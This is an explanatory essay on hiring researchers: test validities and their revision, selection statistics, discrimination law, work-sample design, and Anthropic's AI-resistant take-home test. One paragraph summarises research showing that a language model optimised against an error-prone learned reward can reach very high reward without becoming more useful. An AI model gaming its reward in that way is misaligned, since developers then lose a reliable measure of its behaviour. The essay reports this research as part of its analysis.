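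Both *s* and *r* are uncertain. People applying for the same junior post probably differ less than O'Boyle and Aguinis's researchers, who ranged from students to laboratory heads, so *s* could be well under 1, although their data left out everyone with no papers. Published validities mostly come from supervisors' ratings, and they can stand in for *r* only if ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of output, which is a guess. The formula depends only on the product of *s* and *r*, so overestimating either one by 50% has the same effect on the result.

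### Why the correlation with raw output is lower

Suppose the institute checked its test against the number of papers people wrote, without taking logarithms. It would find a correlation lower than *r*. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and here expected output rises along a curve that gets steeper and steeper. The few enormous values also add a lot of scatter. In the lognormal model, the correlation with raw output is

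*r* × *s* / √(exp(*s*²) − 1)

The correlation with the raw count is 0.76 times *r* when *s* = 1 and 0.51 times *r* when *s* = 1.5. A correlation of 0.4 with log output would therefore fall to 0.31 or 0.21 with the raw count, and even a test that predicted log output perfectly would reach only 0.76 or 0.51.

So an employer should hesitate to dismiss a test that correlates weakly with a count of papers or citations. The money formula also understates the benefit for high scorers, because it assumes that output rises in a straight line with score. With *s* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.6, it predicts that a candidate with a score of 2.06 produces 2.9 times the average, while the lognormal model gives 4.3.

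### How often the best people get the best scores

The candidate with the highest score is usually not the best researcher in the pool. In a large pool where scores and log output both follow bell curves, only about 19% of the people with the top 5% of scores belong to the true top 5% if *r* is 0.4. If *r* is 0.6, about 31% do. (Taking logarithms doesn't change anyone's rank, so it makes no difference here whether output is lognormal or follows a bell curve itself.)

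These numbers seem low for tests that most employers would be happy to have, but they follow from regression toward the mean, which also applies when predicting test scores from performance. With *r* = 0.4, the best of 60 researchers will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average on the job, but their expected test score is only 0.4 × 2.3, or about +0.9, which would rank around eleventh. People who are merely good but were lucky on the test will rank above them, because good researchers far outnumber outstanding ones.

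This makes it risky to cut the list sharply after one test. The table shows what percentage of the true top 5% would remain if the institute kept a given number of its 60 applicants. The percentages are for a large pool cut in the same proportions.

| Applicants kept | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 19% | 31% |
| 6 | 19% | 31% | 48% |
| 12 | 33% | 49% | 68% |
| 20 | 49% | 66% | 83% |
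| 30 | 66% | 81% | 93% |

If its first screen has *r* = 0.4, the institute has to keep a fifth of its applicants to have about an even chance of keeping any given top applicant. With a weaker screen, it has to keep a third.

### Why the top score is too high

The candidate with the highest score tends to do worse than the score predicted, even when the scores have no overall bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which covers any decision where someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. Each estimate may be right on average, but the highest one is more likely than the others to contain a large error in its favour.

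In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options have the same true value and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 too high on average. This overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value. According to the corrected figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), it falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then to 92%. The overestimate is therefore largest when candidates are close in true value, which is also when the choice between them matters least.

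Having more options increases the disappointment, which is the gap between the chosen option's estimated and actual value. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, this gap is about two standard deviations of error with 30 equally good options. The top scorer among the institute's 60 applicants will have a standard score of about 2.3, but at a validity of 0.4 their expected performance is only 0.9. With 600 applicants, the top score would be about 3.1 and the expected performance 1.2. The larger pool produces a better hire, but the gap grows from about 1.4 to 1.9.

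Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker believed before seeing it. For test scores, this means multiplying the standard score by the validity, the same step that corrects for regression toward the mean. If everyone took the same test, the correction shrinks all the forecasts in proportion and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when the evidence is weaker for some candidates than for others. Suppose one applicant scores +2.0 in a casual interview with a validity of 0.2, and another scores +1.2 on a task with a validity of 0.4. Their forecasts are +0.40 and +0.48, so the institute should prefer the second applicant despite the lower score.

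*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction only works if the starting belief is right. If an unusually strong research group sends the institute several applicants, pulling their scores toward the whole pool's average will underrate them. If the institute overestimates its pool, it will still be disappointed.

### When a few scores are very wrong

All these calculations assume that errors in the scores follow a bell curve, so that very large errors are extremely rare. If large errors are more common, choosing only the very top scorers can be worse than choosing less strictly.

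Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and that ability and ordinary test error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 point. Ten applicants have seen the task before, which adds 5 points to their scores. If the employer takes the top 50 scorers, their average ability is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If it takes only the top ten, their average ability is about 0.7, because seven or eight of them had seen the task. If nobody had seen it, the top ten would have averaged 1.9.

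The same problem appears in training AI systems. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgments, and this reward always contains some error. They usually limit how far training can move the model from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed, loosening the limit lets the model become as useful as one likes, but if the error is heavy-tailed, some models can reach any reward, however high, without being more useful than the original.

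The same reasoning applies to applicants. When errors are light-tailed, a huge error is so unlikely that an extraordinary score nearly always reflects some real ability too. When errors are heavy-tailed, one huge error may be the most likely explanation, which makes the score weak evidence of ability. But if ability is even heavier-tailed than the errors, most extraordinary scores will reflect real ability.

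Kwa and colleagues' result holds even when the error is unrelated to true value. In a comment on the related post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, its authors say they assumed independence because it was more interesting to show that things can go wrong even then. In hiring, the error may well be related to value. For example, an applicant who spends their time on self-promotion instead of research would get a higher score and do worse work.

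An employer who picks the few applicants with the most citations is especially likely to choose people whose counts overstate their ability. Citation counts have no upper limit, and one paper with a famous co-author can give a junior researcher a hundred times as many citations as an equally able colleague. A test marked out of 100 limits how large an error can be, though a leaked task can still put the wrong people at the top.

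### Longer shortlists and a second test

The usual way to deal with an unreliable first test is to give the top scorers another one. Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.4 with log output, adding a second raises this to 0.6, and *s* is 1. On the assumptions above, if the institute hires three of its 60 applicants using the first test alone, they will produce about 2.1 times the average. Giving the second test to the top six raises this to about 2.6, giving it to the top 12 raises it to about 2.8, and giving it to all 60 raises it to about 3.0.

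Testing twelve finalists therefore brings roughly four-fifths of the benefit of testing everyone, for a fifth of the cost. Testing the other 48 might be worth it if the second test is another four-hour task, but almost certainly isn't if it is several weeks of paid work. The institute has three posts to fill, so if it shortlisted only three people, the second test couldn't help it choose between them.

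The second test should differ from the first so that it doesn't repeat the same errors. Someone who did well on the first task because they had seen it before would also do well on a close copy. If the second task covers another topic and has a different grader, a fluke is unlikely to happen twice. A candidate who falls from first place to tenth on the second task may just have had a bad day, but if the fall is very large, it is worth finding out why the first score was so high.

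A work-sample task also has to be hard enough to separate the finalists. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* (2019) argues that even experts may differ substantially in traits related to their skill, and that common research practices may hide these differences. An employer can hide them too by setting a task on which most finalists get nearly full marks. The choice would then depend on small slips, even if one finalist could have solved a much harder problem than the rest.

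## Cognitive tests and the revised evidence on hiring methods

An institute can start from published validities when choosing its first and second tests. A cognitive test measures general reasoning with questions about words, numbers and patterns. It is one of the cheapest options and needs no expert to mark it. For decades psychologists also considered it one of the most accurate. Published estimates of its validity now range from 0.16 to 0.74, depending on the jobs, studies and statistical corrections.

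### The 1998 ranking and its revision

The traditional ranking comes from Schmidt and Hunter, whose 1998 review covered 85 years of research. They gave work-sample tests a validity of 0.54, and cognitive tests and structured interviews 0.51 each. They still recommended building a hiring process around the cognitive test, because work samples cost more and suit only applicants who already know the job, and because thousands of studies supported cognitive tests, compared with 89 for structured interviews.

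Sackett and colleagues recalculated the validities in 2022. The table's last column shows how much each one varies between settings, leaving out the lowest and highest tenth.

| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Biographical questionnaires | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
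| Work-sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

(The 2022 figure for biographical questionnaires is for those scored by how well each answer predicted performance in an earlier group of employees. Few research institutes have enough staff to build one.)

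The ranges overlap so much that the order of the methods is only a rough guide. If the validities of the methods vary independently, a structured interview will predict better than a cognitive test in about two settings out of three, and a work sample will do so in about half. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer should look at the bottom of the range as well as the average. They also suspect that some of the variation comes from how carefully employers design their methods, which employers can improve.

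The estimate for cognitive tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31 in two steps. The 0.51 came from John Hunter's analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), the US Employment Service test behind his $80 billion estimate. In jobs of medium complexity, the average observed correlation with supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues dropped the last correction because employers in these studies had not used GATB scores to hire anyone. They then averaged over jobs of all levels of complexity and added newer American studies and two European meta-analyses, lowering the figure from 0.36 to 0.31. Even when they assume less reliable ratings and the most range restriction they consider plausible for studies of current staff, they get only 0.36.

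The estimate for work samples fell because Sackett and colleagues replaced the old evidence, a 1974 review, with a later meta-analysis of 54 studies. Its average observed correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable ratings. The fall didn't come from removing a correction for range restriction, since Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to apply one to their estimate of 0.54. So even if the critics of the 2022 paper are right about range restriction in cognitive tests, that wouldn't justify returning to 0.54 for work samples.

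### Cognitive tests in this century

Much of the evidence on cognitive tests is more than 50 years old. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) therefore pooled only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people, in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*. The average observed correlation with job performance was 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction in the predictive studies, raised it to 0.22. Across the middle 80% of settings, the corrected correlation would range from about 0.08 to 0.36.

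When Sackett and colleagues discussed an earlier version of this analysis, they suggested that the validity may have fallen because manufacturing declined and teamwork grew. Supervisors may now give more credit for being a good colleague, which depends less on reasoning ability. In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) find this unconvincing. They would expect ability to matter more than it used to, because modern jobs require people to learn more and handle more information. They add that the 0.51 figure came from jobs of medium complexity, so it already excluded the simplest factory work.

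Ones and Viswesvaran also suspect that the newer studies are a biased sample. By 2000 most specialists considered the value of cognitive tests settled, so researchers may have been more likely to publish if they had a contrary result or a new test that improved on the old ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, checked for this and found no difference in validity between studies where a new test improved prediction beyond a cognitive test and studies where it didn't, or between published studies and those they got from consultants. They called the check preliminary, but it is the only direct evidence either side offers.

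If the validity fell because ratings now include teamwork, a cognitive test may still predict performance on the technical part of a research job with a validity above 0.22.

### The dispute over range restriction

The dispute is about how much narrower the range of ability was among the employees in these studies than among the applicants for their jobs. Nobody involved questions the correction formulas.

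Sackett and colleagues argued that the range of scores among current staff was only slightly narrower than among applicants, because employers had hired these people by some other method, and different kinds of method rarely correlate above 0.50. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, responded by identifying conditions under which studies of current staff do suffer from substantial restriction. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only if the old hiring method correlates above about 0.70 with the new test and the firm hired no more than about a tenth of its applicants. They think it implausible that the average study met both conditions. Their formal reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, adds that they favour making the correction whenever the necessary information exists. Usually it doesn't,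 because the original studies don't report how the firm chose its staff.

This argument therefore depends on a guess about unrecorded hiring decisions. If many of those firms were already using their own cognitive tests, the old method and the new test would have been nearly the same, and leaving out the correction would be a serious mistake.

Ones and Viswesvaran think the narrower range of ability within a job can be calculated rather than guessed, because the GATB manual reports the standard deviation of scores in every sample. Hunter used these figures, pooling employees from all the jobs to estimate the spread of ability in the working population. He found that the standard deviation within a typical job was 0.67 times as large. Ones and Viswesvaran think it doesn't matter how much of this narrowing comes from hiring and how much from dismissing weak employees, promoting strong ones,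 and losing the best candidates to other offers.

Their argument also assumes that the whole workforce is a good stand-in for the people who apply for a particular job. If applicants for accounting jobs are more alike than workers in general, Hunter's method overstates the restriction. Ones and Viswesvaran cite studies in which the standard deviation among applicants was only about 10% below that of the general population. But according to a blog post, Progress Focused's *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (2024), the researchers Steel and Fariborzi blame the use of national norms for much of the overcorrection and think the true validity may be as low as 0.16.

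Sackett and colleagues then repeated Hunter's method on a newer set of GATB studies, using raw scores from about 38,000 people. After they reduced the pooled standard deviation by 10%, it was only 6% larger than the average standard deviation within a job, compared with 50% in Hunter's analysis. They also cite Salgado and Moscoso (2019), who went back to the technical reports behind Hunter's data and got a ratio of within-job to pooled standard deviation of 0.77 instead of 0.67. The same 10% reduction raises the 0.77 to 0.86.

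Before correction for range restriction, the validity in medium-complexity jobs is 0.36. The standard correction formula raises this to about 0.50 with Hunter's ratio of 0.67, to 0.41 with a ratio of 0.86, and to 0.38 with the ratio of 0.94 from the newer data. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer another formula, designed for employees whom the firm chose by a method other than the test. If the test has a reliability of 0.80, their formula gives about 0.44 instead of 0.41 for the ratio of 0.86.

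Ones and Viswesvaran also say that predictive and concurrent studies find similar validities, which would suggest that both have about the same restriction. But the restriction seems to be worst when the firm used the test itself to hire people. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1984 review in which the observed validity of cognitive tests was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the firm had ignored the scores, and 0.26 where it had used them.

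Sackett and colleagues have the better evidence on the narrow question of whether Hunter's correction was too large, because they tested his figure on similar data and it did not hold up. Their opponents are right that making no correction probably gives an estimate that is a little too low. For the older studies of medium-complexity jobs, an estimate of around 0.4 seems reasonable. The critics still disagree, and Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which defends the continued use of these tests in both hiring and admissions.

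### Complex jobs and able applicants

Researchers do more complex work than the workers in most of these studies, which should make a cognitive test more useful for choosing them. But most researchers have already got through years of selection on ability, which should make the test less useful.

Ones and Viswesvaran break down the older GATB studies by the complexity of the job:

| Jobs | Studies | Observed | Corrected, first formula | Corrected, second formula |
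|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Technical and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semi-skilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Both corrected columns use Hunter's estimates of range restriction, so their values are probably too high. But the observed correlations show the same pattern. If we correct only for unreliable ratings, with a reliability of 0.60, validity is 0.41 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.17 for unskilled ones. The studies from this century found a lower average validity. If validity for professional jobs still exceeds the average by the same proportion, it would be about 0.30 today.

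If ability varies only 60% as much among the institute's applicants as among applicants for professional jobs in general, the validity falls from 0.41 to 0.26, or from 0.30 to 0.19. The 60% is a guess, but most people who apply for research posts have at least one degree from a selective university.

Correcting this lower figure upward for range restriction would be wrong, because the narrow group here is the whole applicant pool. A cognitive test might rank the general public very well by their potential as researchers, but the institute is choosing only among its applicants.

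Extra ability can still be useful in an able group even when test scores there correlate only weakly with performance. The review *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* rejects the claims that scores stop mattering above some threshold and that they are unrelated to creativity. An extra ten points may make as much difference at the top of the scale as in the middle. But applicants who are all near the top differ by fewer points, so other differences, such as persistence or taste in research questions, account for more of the variation in their work. A test written for the general workforce has the further problem that many research applicants will get nearly everything right.

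### Graduate admission tests

Many graduate schools have for decades required applicants to take a standardised test such as the GRE, and a department can later compare its students' scores with the number of papers they publish. This comparison is relevant to research employers, but it's very hard to interpret because the department only has results for the students it admitted.

Suppose that, among applicants, test scores and recommendation letters each correlate 0.30 with later research output and are uncorrelated with each other. If a department weights the two equally and admits the top tenth, the correlation between test scores and research output among those admitted will be only about 0.07.

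That is even lower than the 0.13 it would be if the department had admitted the top tenth on test scores alone, because applicants with poor test scores only got in if their letters were excellent. Among the admitted students, those with lower scores therefore tend to have stronger letters (the correlation in this example is about −0.7), and the two advantages nearly cancel out. A professor who sees that the students with low scores do just as well as the others might conclude that the test is useless, but it is exactly as good as the letters, which would look useless for the same reason.

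When an institute hires on several kinds of evidence, selection will also weaken the correlation between test scores and performance among its own staff, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence against a test. A clearly positive correlation would be stronger evidence for the test, because it would have remained despite that selection.

### Learning the job

Nearly all these validities are based on supervisors' ratings of overall performance, and cognitive tests may predict other outcomes better. According to Sackett and colleagues, studies have long found that cognitive ability very strongly predicts how well people learn, and a cognitive test remains the best available choice for jobs with long and expensive training. They note that nobody has yet re-examined the studies of learning for the range-restriction problem.

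Ability may affect performance mainly through what people learn. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reported that cognitive tests predict performance on carefully constructed work samples better than they predict supervisors' ratings. In civilian jobs, he found a correlation of 0.80 both between ability and job knowledge and between job knowledge and performance. These numbers may be too high, because his corrections were later criticized, but the mechanism is plausible. It suggests that a cognitive test is most useful for applicants who haven't had the chance to learn the work yet. A physicist moving into AI safety may know too little about the field to show much on a work sample, but a reasoning test could show how fast she would learn it. The institute can directly assess what someone with five years in the field has learned.

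People's day-to-day performance depends on effort as well as ability, so Sackett and colleagues expect ability to predict this less accurately than their performance when they try their hardest. Research projects last for months, often with little supervision, so a high test score doesn't show whether someone will use their ability.

### What a cognitive test adds to a work sample

Most research employers will use a work sample anyway, so they need to know how much a cognitive test would add. The two overlap, with a correlation of about 0.38. On Schmidt and Hunter's figures, adding a cognitive test to a work sample raises validity from 0.54 to 0.63. On the 2022 figures, validity rises from 0.33 to 0.39, or only to about 0.35 if the cognitive test's own validity is the lower 0.22 from this century's studies.

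For the institute with three posts and 60 applicants, that last increase is worth about $5,500 a year. If the test takes an hour and candidates' time is worth $75 an hour, it uses $4,500 of their time in total. So the test roughly pays for itself in the first year, before any licence fees, and is worth more if the hires stay longer. Using it as a first screen could also save money by reducing the number of work samples the institute has to mark, but a screen this weak would reject many of the best applicants unless the cutoff were low.

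Woods and Patterson go further in a 2024 review of cognitive tests for graduate and professional jobs. According to the University of Surrey (2024), they want employers to give the scores less weight immediately and eventually replace the tests. Their reasons include the weaker evidence of validity and the tests' effect on who gets into these professions.

### Group differences and discrimination law

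White test-takers in the United States score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black test-takers on cognitive tests, according to figures collected by Sackett and colleagues. The gap is 0.67 on work samples, 0.54 on job knowledge tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. These figures are approximate because some of them mix applicants with current employees. The gaps could also be different among people with research degrees.

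A gap in average scores has its largest effect when an employer is very selective. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and 30% of white applicants pass the cutoff. With a gap of 0.79 standard deviations, about 9% of Black applicants pass, roughly a third of the white rate. If only 5% of white applicants pass, the Black rate is 0.7%, about a seventh of the white rate. If the employer replaced the cognitive test with a work sample and still passed 5% of white applicants, the Black rate would be about a fifth of the white rate. With a structured interview, it would be about three-fifths.

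*Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing* also rejects the claim that the tests are biased predictors, which would mean they systematically misjudge how well members of one group will perform. But even an unbiased test exaggerates group differences if its validity is low. With a validity of 0.31, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations in scores predicts a gap of only about 0.24 in job performance. An employer who could see performance directly and hired the top 5% of white applicants would hire Black applicants at about three-fifths of that rate, compared with a seventh if it hired by test score.

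American law restricts tests with this effect. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not use a test that disproportionately excludes one race unless the test relates to the job, even if the employer never meant to discriminate. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 wrote this principle into statute. It also banned employers from closing the gap by adjusting scores or setting separate cutoffs by race or sex. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute, and rejected applicants can still sue. The federal statute covers employers with at least 15 employees, so a very small institute may only have to consider state law. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires an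 employer to justify a test that puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

A work sample is easier to defend than a cognitive test under these rules, even though its score gap is nearly as large. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer could justify a test by showing that its content closely matches the job, except for tests of general intelligence, which required evidence that scores predict performance. An institute that hires three people a year can't produce that evidence from its own records. It would have to rely on studies of similar jobs, and few of those studies are about researchers.

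Leaving out cognitive tests for the sake of diversity seems to worsen hiring much less than psychologists used to think. Sackett and colleagues calculated the loss of validity for a process that combines six methods: a cognitive test, a biographical questionnaire, a structured interview, and tests of conscientiousness, integrity and judgment in work situations. With the old validity estimates, leaving out the cognitive test cut the validity of the whole process from 0.66 to 0.46. With the revised estimates, validity falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) examined the same six methods and concluded that leaving out cognitive tests generally reduces validity little or not at all and makes hiring rates substantially more equal across groups. Employers would still have to give up some validity to bring the ratio of hiring rates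 up to four-fifths.

These results depend on the lower validities, so Ones and Viswesvaran would not accept them. The six methods also did not include work samples. A research institute that drops its cognitive test but gives most of the weight to a work sample would keep a large score gap.

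## Work-sample tests for research jobs

A *work-sample test* gives applicants a short task taken from the job, or closely modelled on it, and someone who knows the work scores the result. A cognitive test measures one ability that good research requires, and the employer has to guess how much that ability matters. A work-sample test can measure several abilities together, in roughly the proportions the job demands. For example, an applicant who has to find out why an AI model has stopped learning, under a deadline, needs reasoning, knowledge of the tools and a habit of checking the boring explanations first.

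A work-sample test suits only people who have had the chance to learn the job. Like a cognitive test, it measures what applicants can do when they try hard, which may not be what they will do eight months into a project that is going badly.

### How the estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.33

The old figure of 0.54 comes from Hunter and Hunter, who did not list the studies behind it, and from a 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino. Roth, Bobko and McFarland re-examined this older literature in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (2005) and excluded much of it before calculating the estimate that Sackett and colleagues adopted.

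Roth and colleagues counted a test as a work sample only if people carried out actual tasks, but some of the tests were written tests of job knowledge or questions about what people would do in an imagined situation. Other studies compared only the best third of workers with the worst third. Dropping the middle third spreads the scores out, which is the reverse of range restriction. If scores follow a bell curve, this raises their standard deviation by about 21%, and a true correlation of 0.30 appears as 0.36.

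The worst fault was that in some studies the person who rated job performance had also run the work sample or knew its scores. Six correlations from such studies averaged 0.69. That average probably reflects how consistently people judge others more than how well the test works. An institute where one manager marks the tests and later rates the hires would inflate its results in the same way.

The age of the studies explains part of the drop to 0.33. The corrected figure was 0.40 for studies published up to 1982 and 0.31 for later ones. But even the older studies fall well short of 0.54 once the faulty ones are excluded.

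All but one of the correlations came from current staff rather than job applicants, and Roth and colleagues lacked the data to correct for range restriction, so the validity among applicants could be somewhat above 0.33. They found no clear trend with job complexity, on a scale with scientists at the top, so there is no reason here to expect work samples to predict performance much better or worse for researchers.

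### Designing and marking a task

An institute with three posts and 60 applicants should begin by identifying what its best researchers do that its average ones don't. If all its researchers can run an experiment but only some notice when a result is too good to be true, the task should include such a result. A task that covers writing, coding, statistics and strategy in one afternoon measures each badly and is hard to mark.

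Every applicant should get the same materials and the same amount of time, with the limit enforced by software. If applicants time themselves, a brilliant answer may only reflect extra hours of work. Employers should also provide background reading, because people already in their circles will know things that other applicants don't. When BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, hired a strategist, it published the context for the test in advance, emailed the task when each applicant was ready to start, and paid applicants for their time.

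Nearly all the small organisations in AI safety and neighbouring fields use work tests, according to *High-impact roles hire differently. Here's what you need to know*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. The tests often contain more than anyone can finish, so applicants have to decide what matters most. This can backfire for a research post, because someone slow and careful will lose marks even though a research project allows months.

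The institute should write the scoring guide before anyone takes the test. An applicant might score 0 for accepting the suspicious result, 1 for doubting it without giving a reason, 2 for finding that some test data had leaked into the training data, and 3 for also estimating how much the leak inflated the result. Long answers take longer to mark, and each extra minute per applicant adds an hour of marking across 60 applicants.

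Graders shouldn't know whose work they are reading, because a vague paragraph seems deeper when it comes from someone with a famous supervisor. The institute can replace names with numbers, though 80,000 Hours warns that applicants sometimes reveal their identity by mistake. Two people should mark independently and compare only afterwards. Large gaps between their marks usually mean the marking guide is unclear. It also helps if each grader marks one question for all the applicants before starting the next, so that a harsh grader is equally harsh to everyone.

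Finally, a few staff members should take the test under the same conditions as candidates. If the senior researchers do no better than the newest assistant, the test is measuring something that doesn't matter in the job. Staff know the institute's tools and habits, so a task that takes them two hours may take a good outsider three.

### What four research tasks leave out

*Debugging training code* is the easiest research task to mark. The institute takes a program that trains a small model, plants five faults in it, and counts how many the applicant finds and fixes. A good set would include faults that don't crash the program, such as accidentally evaluating the model on its training data. The score is a good measure of care and technical skill, but it doesn't show whether the applicant would have trained a model worth having.

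In one test, applicants criticise a published study that was later found to have a serious flaw. The marks should go to those who find the flaw that overturns the conclusion, since anyone can list minor complaints. The test doesn't show whether applicants can finish a study of their own, which some excellent critics never do.

*Planning an experiment* tests a more central part of research. Applicants get a question and a fixed amount of computing time, and explain what they would run and what they would learn from each possible result. The plans are hard to grade because experts may disagree about which is best, and an applicant may write an appealing plan without being able to carry it out.

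*Replicating a result* does test how well an applicant carries out research. The applicant gets the data and one figure from a paper, tries to reproduce the figure, and has to cope when the numbers don't match. This test takes the longest of the four, and bad luck with the software can take up half the time.

In all four tasks the employer has chosen the problem. Picking questions worth answering may be the most valuable thing a researcher does, but a test of a few hours offers little chance to see it. Having applicants choose between three questions and defend the choice in a page shows some of this judgment. Only longer work, such as a paid trial or a fellowship, shows whether someone persists after a month of failed runs.

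### Several short tasks instead of one long one

One task is a small sample of what someone can do. Suppose 30% of the variance in marks on a short task comes from research skill that carries over to other tasks, and the remaining 70% from luck, the grader, and whether the topic suited the applicant. Marks on two such tasks would then correlate at 0.3, which is the reliability of a single task.

If an applicant does *k* tasks and the institute adds up the marks, the skill counts *k* times, so its variance grows by *k*². The other influences differ from task to task and partly cancel out, so their variance grows only by *k*. With *q* for the reliability of one task, the share of the total's variance that comes from skill is

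*k*²*q* / (*k*²*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)) = *kq* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so the table also shows how validity increases from 0.20 for a single task.

| Number of tasks | Reliability of the total | Validity of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

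Most of the benefit comes from the first few tasks. Going from five tasks to ten adds only 0.03 to the validity, and no number of tasks could raise it above 0.37, because the skill the tasks share predicts job performance only that well.

By the same formula, a second task helps more than a second grader. If the 70% consists of 40% for how well the topic suits the applicant and 30% for grading error, two graders on one task would raise its reliability from 0.30 to 0.35. Two tasks with a different grader for each would raise it to 0.46 for the same amount of marking, though they would take twice as much of the applicant's time. Even an unlimited number of graders on the single task would raise it only to 0.43, because they would remove the grading error but not the effect of the topic.

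A fairer comparison holds the total time fixed. Eight half-hour tasks are together more reliable than one four-hour task with a reliability of 0.45, as long as each has a reliability above about 0.09, which is a low threshold. But half-hour tasks can't show whether someone can navigate a large, unfamiliar program. If the job is mostly that, the short tasks are a poor substitute, however reliable they are. For the institute, two or three tasks of about an hour each look like a sensible compromise.

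### Anthropic's take-home test

The fullest published account of a technical work sample comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes a test for performance engineers, who make AI programs run faster on specialised chips. In late 2023 the company needed to hire more of them than its usual interviews could handle, so Hume spent two weeks building a simulated chip and a slow program to run on it. Applicants had four hours to make the program finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps) as possible.

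The test follows much of the advice above. It had many separate improvements to find, so that results didn't depend on a single insight, and there was more to do than even strong applicants could finish. It required no background in AI. Applicants worked in their own editor with nobody watching, and Hume let them use AI tools, as they would on the job.

Over 1,000 people have taken the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. The top scorer in the first batch soon worked around a software fault that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and their scores gave the company the confidence to hire them. These are good signs, but Hume does not report whether scores correlated with later performance, and nobody tracked the people who scored badly and went elsewhere.

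By May 2025 more than half of the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human within the four-hour limit. If applicants may use AI, no one has to score lower than the model does alone, so the test stops distinguishing between applicants who would have scored below that level. This does little harm to an employer who hires one applicant in twenty while the model's score is average, but it becomes serious when the model reaches the score needed to get hired.

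Hume started a second version of the test at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because finding a free four-hour slot was delaying applications by weeks. This version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped, wrongly concluding that no further progress was possible. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick it had missed. At two hours, it had matched the best human score, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude.

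Colleagues suggested asking applicants to do much better than Claude alone. Hume worried that people would spend half their time reading the problem while the model was already solving it, and that the best strategy might be to just watch it work. He tried a harder problem from his own work, about rearranging data on a chip, and Opus 4.5 solved that too. Many engineers had struggled with the same problem, so the model had many examples to draw on.

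In his third version, Hume stopped trying to make the test resemble the job. It consists of puzzles, inspired by a family of programming games, in a tiny, unusual programming language that neither people nor models have much experience with. Applicants try to write the shortest program that works, and must decide for themselves whether to build debugging tools. Opus 4.5 did badly. Scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work, and one of Hume's best colleagues has outscored every applicant so far. A correlation with past work is weaker evidence for the test than a correlation with later performance would be, since Anthropic could have looked at the past work directly. But using separate puzzles probably makes the total score more reliable, as the Spearman-Brown formula implies.

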